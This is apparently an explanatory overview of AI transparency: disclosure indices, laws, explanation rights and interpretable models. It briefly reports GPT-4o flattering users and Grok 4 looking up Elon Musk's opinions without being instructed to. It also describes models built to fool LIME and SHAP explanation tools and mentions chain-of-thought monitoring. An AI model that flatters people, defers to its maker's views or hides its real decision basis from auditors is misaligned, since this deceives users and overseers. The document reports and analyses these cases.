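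### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other products, such as chatbots, build on. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that make foundation models on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 companies and the main model of each.

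The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and what the company forbids them to do. One indicator is whether the company has measured how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, since a high score means little if the model was trained on the test questions.

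The researchers asked 23 companies to send a report covering every indicator, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89% of the 1,300 cases. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into responding.

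A point also doesn't show whether the company behaved well. A developer gets the point for disclosing its energy use, however much it used. It can even get the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

### What companies disclose

The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their data and most about the rules and protections they offer customers.

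| Area | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and energy | 26% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules for users | 69% |
| Protections for customers who build on the model | 75% |

Even the better-documented areas are hard for outsiders to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone who sues the company. Copyright lawsuits give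 companies a similar reason to withhold information about training data.

These pressures can't be the whole explanation, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's choices. IBM may also have had less to lose by disclosing, since it put the cost of one of its models at $10 million, a small sum by the standards of the leading developers.

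### Whether companies are becoming more secretive

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, and the index team announced the new results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The fall overstates the change in transparency because the researchers kept only nine indicators as they were. They reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with a stricter standard.

The list of companies also changed. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points. Five companies that averaged 62.6 in 2024 dropped out, and four that averaged 21.5 in 2025 came in. Most of the fall in the overall average therefore comes from scoring different companies, and the harder questions probably account for some of the remaining 6 points.

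Individual cases are better evidence that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to send a report fell from 74% to 30%.

No newer edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026, but several studies from that year measure parts of the same problem. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 of the index's requirements, all about the first and largest stage of training, to 41 entries, each a model release or a group of variants. The entries met 8.9 requirements on average. Downloadable models whose developers had not published enough for others to reproduce them met between 1 and 10, while models with open code and data met between 14 and 18. Access to a model's weights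 evidently gives people little information about how its developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the training data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

Any single figure for transparency depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, and a different set can give a much better impression. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the AI Act's documentation requirements, and the average was 64%. Apertus, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act, came first with 90%.

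Voluntary disclosures are also hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) looked at what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about how well people can monitor their models' visible reasoning. All three publish something, but Anthropic defines and measures the relevant properties differently from the other two, so readers cannot easily tell whose models are easier to monitor.

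### The case for secrecy

A developer that publishes its training methods lets every rival use them without repeating the failed experiments, so the rivals can spend less and charge less. If this happened regularly, investors would have less reason to fund the experiments, and developers would make fewer improvements. Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy because a competitor can use a patented method for choosing training data without leaving much trace of it in the finished model.

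Disclosure can also help people game the systems that make decisions about them. If a tax office published the exact signs that trigger an audit, people who cheat would avoid showing them. The office would then have to check more taxpayers who are honest or let more fraud through.

The most serious arguments for secrecy concern misuse and security. A list of prompts that got past a chatbot's filters is useful to researchers, but also to anyone else who wants to get past them. A detailed account of how a company guards its model's weights could help a thief steal them and run the model without its safeguards. Most of the victims would be people outside the company. Publication is also irreversible, while a company that has kept too much secret can still publish it later.

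### Who benefits from secrecy

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that some of these drawbacks are real but doubt that companies and agencies should weigh them themselves. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. They regard organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, to varying degrees. Secrecy may protect such an organisation from rivals or cheats, but it can also hide a cheap or biased system from the public. Either way, the organisation has the same reason to claim that it legitimately needs secrecy.

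They answer the gaming argument with four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure makes gaming a serious threat:

1. The system judges people by an imperfect substitute for what it is meant to measure.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

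Age fails the second condition, since nobody can change it. Paying bills on time for years fails the fourth, because someone who does so really is a better credit risk. New York City assigns school places partly by random numbers, and officials have defended keeping the details from parents partly on the grounds that parents could game the process. But knowing how the city uses a random number would not let parents change it.

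Cofone and Strandburg argue that the law allows trade secrecy because it rewards innovation, and usually only for a time. A rival can buy an ordinary product and take it apart to learn how it works. It can't do that with a system that rejects loan applicants one by one inside a bank, so the secret may last far longer than the investment justifies. When a government pays a company to build a system, the contract can cover the cost of development. Buyers and the public often can't judge the quality of such a system even after using it, so without some disclosure a bad system may earn as much as a good one.

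Their main proposal is to publish each system's outcomes for different groups, along with its "error profile", which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake and about whom. Suppose an insurer's tool assesses 600 valid claims and 400 invalid ones. It wrongly rejects 90 of the valid claims, or 15%, and wrongly accepts 4 of the invalid ones, or 1%. The difference suggests that someone may have tuned the tool to save money at the claimants' expense. Publishing these figures would not show a dishonest claimant how to cheat or a rival how to copy the tool.

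There can be a good reason for a system to make one type of error more often than another. A cancer screening tool, for example, should probably raise more false alarms than it misses tumours. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose that a lopsided error profile create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could rebut by justifying the pattern. An organisation that could not produce a profile would fail the minimum standard. The hidden denial figures in the nH Predict case are the sort of information they have in mind.

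More sensitive information can go to fewer people:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Outcomes and error rates for different groups | The public |
| Purpose, data sources and general design | Usually the public |
| Code and detailed design | Auditors or a regulator, in confidence |
| Documents in a lawsuit | The other side's lawyers and experts, under a court order |

This makes blanket secrecy much harder to defend. One remaining difficulty is that auditors and regulators have their own interests, as Cofone and Strandburg concede. An auditor who depends on a company for work may not want to find much wrong with it.

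The scheme also fits a hiring tool better than a chatbot. Cofone and Strandburg say that it covers generative systems and agents too, using equivalent measures of error, but a model that people use for thousands of purposes has no single error profile. Their conditions for gaming also don't address an attacker who wants help with a crime. For information that could help such an attacker, the choice of audience matters most. A regulator can study the prompts that defeat a filter without the developer posting them online. Security concerns don't rule out all public disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft. Those two had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

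### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union and California have both turned part of this choice into a duty, and both give different information to different readers.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Technical documentation for a high-risk system | Authorities and bodies that check compliance | December 2027 or August 2028 |
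| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for a high-risk system | Deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that people are dealing with AI, and marks on AI-generated content | People who use the system or come across the content | August 2026, with a later date for some marks |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation for a general-purpose model | The AI Office and national authorities on request; a version for companies that build on the model | August 2025 |
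| AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of the content used for training | The public | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The public | January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |

Under Article 11, the developer of a high-risk system must document its design, data, testing and risk management before selling it. Article 13 requires the developer to give the deployer a more practical document covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how people should oversee it. The law that postponed both duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the duties would have begun for systems in sensitive uses.

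The instructions required by Article 13 are only as useful as the measurements in them. A hospital that received Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis model in such instructions would still have needed someone to check them on its own patients.

Under Article 50, a chatbot's developer must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and deployers must label deepfakes. Developers must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. These notices and labels let people ask for a human or treat a video with suspicion, but people still don't learn from them how the system works or why it treated them as it did.

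The public gets more information about general-purpose models, though less than the authorities do. Documentation under Article 53 includes the computing power used in training and the model's known or estimated energy use, two of the areas where companies were least open, according to the index. Companies give those figures to the AI Office or a national authority if it asks. The published summary must describe the main sources of training data but need not list every work.

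California relies more on publication. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a developer's framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and governs its own use of its models. Its reports on new models must cover their capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, and any outside evaluations. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must generally say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This comes close to the graded disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to CalMatters' page on SB 53.

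Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to publish how many people use a model or what they use it for, figures researchers need to turn incident counts into rates. Busuioc and colleagues complained that the 2022 draft of the AI Act was mainly about secrecy, because so much information would go only to authorities bound by confidentiality. The final law added the public summary of training data, and most high-risk systems in sensitive uses will be listed in a public database. The complaint still largely applies to the technical documentation, which journalists and academics will have no right to see.

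### Grok's system prompts

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's earnings. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

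Outsiders could then read the instructions and follow changes to them. In early July they saw a new instruction for Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the claims were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line. Many people assumed the line had caused the posts. A few days later xAI instead blamed instructions in old code that also fed into the bot, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI had found them by removing instructions and watching what changed. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment without a copy of the whole system, so they could not check which explanation was right.

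They also had to trust that the text on GitHub was the text Grok was using. They couldn't see who had made the change in May, or how training had shaped the model before it received any prompt. That same July, the programmer Simon Willison and others noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. The searches appeared in its visible reasoning, but its system prompt contained no instruction to make them. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. Readers could use the prompt to rule out an explicit instruction, the simplest explanation, but not to confirm xAI's account.

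A published prompt gives outsiders only a small part of the information they might want. In the 2025 index, xAI earned three of the four points for disclosing how its model should behave but tied for the lowest overall score.

### Telling a fault from a choice

When a model does something strange, people outside the company that made it often can't tell whether the company intended that behaviour. A published statement of intended behaviour helps them tell. OpenAI first released one, the Model Spec, in May 2024. It describes how models should weigh instructions from OpenAI, companies that build on its models, and users, and how they should handle difficult requests.

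The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic. When a GPT-4o update began flattering users two months later, outsiders could see for themselves that the model was departing from OpenAI's stated aims. If the company had published nothing, it could have called the flattery a mistake or a feature, depending on how people reacted. A published policy is just as useful when the model follows it, because critics who dislike the behaviour then know to challenge the policy rather than report a bug.

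However, the company writes the statement and can make it vague or change it. Publishing the statement also doesn't show that training made the model behave as described. Outsiders can test this to some extent by giving the model cases that the statement covers and comparing its answers with the statement.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The best evidence that disclosure can reduce harm comes from mining. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to include their safety records in them. The records were already available on a government website. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared mines whose owners were subject to the rule with other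 mines. Injuries at the mines covered by the rule fell by 13% and safety citations by 11% relative to the others, but productivity fell too. The rule seems to have worked by bringing the records to investors' attention.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products for guessing from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The products made far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 with two additional companies and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

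| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved greatly, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those the first audit had found in the named companies. This is good evidence that public criticism made a difference, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so their products might have been improving as well. The named companies also knew which test they had failed and may have improved more on it than in ordinary use. The audit did not require any company to disclose anything, since the researchers could test the products themselves.

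### AI incidents and securities filings

Companies registered with the SEC must also disclose their "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability if they mislead investors. In principle, harm to other people should appear in the filings once it threatens to cost the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether it does, using their merged collection of 9,001 AI incidents.

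The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had developed or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. AI models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. The main model's labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether it had ever disclosed that type of risk.

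| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44%) | 7 (under 1%) |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 (5%) | 950 (50%) |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that was missing from the company's filings both before and after the incident. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet had not warned investors about that type of harm.

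Disclosure varied greatly with the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable news. Some of this gap could arise because companies disclose few types of risk and have different mixes of incidents. To check, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 29% of the harms to society, but they actually did so for 1%.

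Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A driver injured by a faulty car can sue its maker, but a reader who now finds less independent news usually cannot sue Google. The researchers could not test this directly because they observed what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them. The explanation fits the pattern well except in fraud cases. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of these, perhaps because scams cost the victims more than the platform.

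The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This drop does not necessarily show progress, because a company can match more incidents by adding a general warning about AI to every filing. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed, and their disclosures became less closely linked to later breaches.

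Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise the warning in its filings to mention the technology, product or harm involved. The study leaves out companies not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents in the collection than any registered company except Alphabet.

The study measures what companies told investors, so it cannot show whether disclosure made AI safer. The changes in conduct it mentions had other causes. Meta, for example, shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

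### Seeing and controlling

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without being able to control it. Disclosure depends on somebody understanding the information and having the power to act on it. Otherwise, people may only learn that they are powerless. A company can also bury an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones, and a description of a system soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine how a system interacts with the staff, institutions and incentives around it, as well as what is inside it.

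Robodebt supports the argument that disclosure alone may not create accountability, because people could read the formula and still couldn't stop the scheme. The mining study is harder to reconcile with a pessimistic version of that argument. The safety records had been public for years, and including them in reports that investors read was enough to reduce injuries. In the facial analysis audits, buyers could compare products, and the companies could fix the fault by releasing a new version. A disclosure rule is more likely to work if the information reaches someone who can penalize the company, and if the company can avoid the penalty by behaving better.

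California's SB 53 partly achieves this by letting the state's attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But the developer writes the framework and may later weaken a promise in it, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

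## Duties to explain individual decisions

Published information helps people judge a system as a whole, but someone a bank has turned down usually wants to know why the system gave that result in their own case. American and European judges have differed on how much a person can demand to know when a company treats the workings of its system as a secret.

### The ruling on Loomis's sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected to the use of his COMPAS scores at sentencing. He argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information because the formula was secret, that the scores described groups and so denied him an individual sentence, and that they took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three objections but restricted how judges may use the scores.

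On secrecy, the court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge. The report also listed 21 questions about his record with their answers, such as his 12 previous arrests, so he could have corrected a wrong answer. But he could not find out how much each answer counted. If the formula gave too much weight to old arrests, for example, he had no way to show it.

The court partly agreed with Loomis about groups, because COMPAS can identify groups of offenders who are likely to reoffend but can't predict whether a particular member will. Judges therefore may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate.

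Any report to a judge that contains COMPAS scores must now carry five warnings:

- The maker has relied on secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
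- The maker designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had later said that it would have been the same without the scores. This statement is weak evidence, since the same judge had cited the scores at sentencing as a reason for ruling out probation.

The warnings are also hard to apply. A judge who reads that a tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or to ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, yet the majority refused a written submission from the company that made it. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to consider the tool's secrecy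 and its use of gender, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records, but the Court declined to hear the case.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

Europeans have a stronger right under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. The right applies at least to decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful" requires.

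A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information indicating that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the city authority enforcing the ruling would not make the company add anything. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to say what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over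 a year, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the system is complex. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent to CK.

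The ruling helps people understand a decision more than it helps them check whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information. CK had reason to be suspicious only because her good rating did not fit with the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a plausible but false reason for a bad rating, she would probably have believed it. An expert would need something like the formula to detect the false reason, and a person in CK's position cannot count on receiving it.

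The judges ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. They also held that EU law does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

A company must let a judge see its trade secrets in a dispute about a €10 phone contract, while in Wisconsin neither Loomis nor the judge who sent him to prison knew how COMPAS weighed his answers. The comparison is limited because the GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, which falls under a separate EU data protection law. The right is also slow to enforce. CK's case went back to Vienna for another decision more than five years after the first Austrian ruling.

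### Article 86 of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act* contains a second right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those a system makes alone | Those a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
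| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for using the data | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Start | May 2018 | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 covers the sensitive uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, the trade body for European leasing companies, notes that these uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. If a bank employee refuses a loan because of a score, the applicant could therefore ask what part the score played, even though a person made the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

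The start date is uncertain for the same reason as with the duty to report serious incidents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the wording of Article 86, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the amending law postponed only particular duties and kept the general date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 a bank could reasonably argue that its scoring system is not yet legally high-risk. The exemption for systems already on the market may delay the right to an explanation further.

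### Explaining a refused loan

A lender that has to explain a decision will usually tell the applicant either what would have changed the result or how much each piece of information counted.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

*z* = −2 + 0.05 × income − 1.2 × missed payments,

where income is in thousands of euros a year, and approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment gets −2 + 2 − 1.2 = −1.2, so the lender refuses. If *z* comes from a standard statistical model of repayment, the chance that this applicant will repay is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. (A score of 0 means a chance of 50%, and a real lender would want much better odds.)

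An explanation of what would have changed the result is called a counterfactual. This applicant has two simple ones. With an income of €64,000, the score would have been −2 + 3.2 − 1.2 = 0, and with no missed payment it would have been −2 + 2 = 0. Both explanations are true, but they are very different as advice. Few people can raise their income by 60%, and nobody can undo a missed payment, though it may disappear from the record in time.

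Neither explanation shows whether the rule is fair. The formula treats one missed payment as equal to €24,000 of yearly income. Judging whether this is reasonable requires knowing how often people with one missed payment repay their loans, and whether the rule predicts repayment equally well for different groups. An explanation given to one applicant includes neither. It is still useful if the lender has a fact wrong, because an applicant who never missed a payment will see the mistake at once.

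The other kind of explanation gives each input a score for its influence. In a formula like this one, the influence of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and some reference value. The result depends on whom the lender uses as the reference:

| Applicant compared with | Influence of income | Influence of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (earns 50, 0.5 missed payments) | −0.5 | −0.6 |
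| Average approved applicant (earns 70, 0.2 missed payments) | −1.5 | −0.96 |
| Someone with no income and no missed payments | +2 | −1.2 |

In the first comparison the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal, and in the second it is income. In the third, income counts in the applicant's favour. All of these figures are correct and describe the same decision. The lender can choose which comparison to use, and the applicant may not know this.

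In a complex model, the effect of one input also depends on the others. Suppose the lender takes off another point only when an applicant has both a low income and a missed payment. If you start with an applicant who has neither and add the low income first, the score stays the same, and the missed payment then seems responsible for the whole point. If you add them in the other order, the low income seems responsible. SHAP, a popular method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), averages over every possible order and attributes half a point to each input. With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million orders, so the software normally estimates the average. LIME, from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), instead creates many slight variations on the applicant, records how the model scores them, and fits a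 simple formula to the results.

### Why explanations of complex models can mislead

Anyone can check explanations of the two-input formula with a calculator. For a complex model, people usually have to trust the explanation software, and different software gives different answers. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), Brughmans, Melis and Martens compared 12 methods for finding counterfactuals on 40 datasets, producing more than 192,000 explanations. The methods disagreed so much that someone choosing among them could include or leave out particular features at will.

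A lender could use this freedom to hide discrimination. Suppose it secretly takes off 0.8 points for living in a certain postcode. An applicant there with an income of €40,000 and one missed payment now scores −2. The lender can truthfully write, "You would have been approved with an income of €80,000," and the applicant learns nothing about the postcode. A neighbour just outside the postcode with the same record would have needed only €64,000. The two could discover the difference by comparing letters, but only if they knew to do so. Under the Austrian ruling, this letter should not be enough, since people are entitled to understand which of their data the company used, but an applicant who doesn't suspect anything is unlikely to complain.

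Companies can also manipulate the model itself. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on made-up cases, which often look unlike real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected the made-up cases. These models discriminated by race or gender on real cases but used a harmless feature on the made-up ones, so the explanation software often reported the harmless feature as the main reason for the models' decisions.

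More recent work shows that an exact calculation would not solve the problem. In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2025), Yuan and Dasgupta proved that a model can rearrange people's scores according to a trait such as gender without the change showing up in the averages behind SHAP. Software that estimates those averages detected some of the attacks, with varying success. *X-Hacking* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler method. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but rely on different inputs, so a developer who wants a particular explanation can automatically search for a model that gives it. Every model in the search is defensible and its explanation may be correct, so an outsider who sees only the final model would find nothing wrong.

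These studies show that such manipulation is possible, but not how often lenders or employers do it. Even an honest company may not know which of several conflicting explanations is right. A language model's own account of its reasons would not resolve this, because that account may not match how the model reached its answer.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should avoid this problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives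 it does not know whether their case is among them.

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin disputes this for data made up of meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of arrests. When many different models fit such data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

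1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They are not necessarily fair, but anyone can see what there is to object to. Loomis was 31 and had 12 previous arrests, so he would probably have fallen under the third rule. He could have seen the reason for the prediction and argued that his record was misleading. A younger man could see that the first rule uses his sex, whereas Loomis was never able to establish whether his COMPAS score did.

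Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in important decisions only when a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either rule would put the burden of proof on the organisation. Companies have little reason to look for readable alternatives, because it is hard to charge for a short formula.

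Rudin's argument is strongest for credit, benefits and sentencing, where most of the data are named facts. It is weaker for images, sound and ordinary text. A single pixel in an X-ray has no meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Researchers have built image models that justify a classification by pointing to similar parts of known examples, but nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model. Complex models can also do better on ordinary medical records. At every hospital group that tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model, the more complex second version was more accurate than the weighted sum it replaced. This doesn't refute Rudin, because nobody compared the second version with the best readable model that experts could have built from the same data, as her reporting rule would require.

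### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that requiring explanations in medicine could deprive patients of a more accurate system. He also argues that people who would reject an opaque diagnosis already accept opaque treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it relieved pain, before anyone knew how, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because it steadies patients' moods, though they still don't fully know why.

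Explanations can also give false confidence. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But when researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo in a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. A doctor who asked only for a convincing explanation would have kept prescribing them. Alex John London therefore wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

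A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is close to the kind of test London has in mind. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored the X-rays for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

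| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group did not have more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% fewer X-rays to read. Researchers could establish this without explaining how the system arrived at a risk score. An explanation could not have established it, because a system's explanations can be sensible even if it misses many tumours. The trial strongly supports London's argument when the question is whether to use the system for screening.

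The size of the benefit is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Most of the improvement came from 76 additional cancers found at screening. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so the AI probably helped find tumours that would otherwise have been found after the trial's follow-up, or never. Finding these tumours earlier could save lives if they were dangerous, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if they would never have caused harm. Researchers will need longer follow-up to tell how many there were of each kind.

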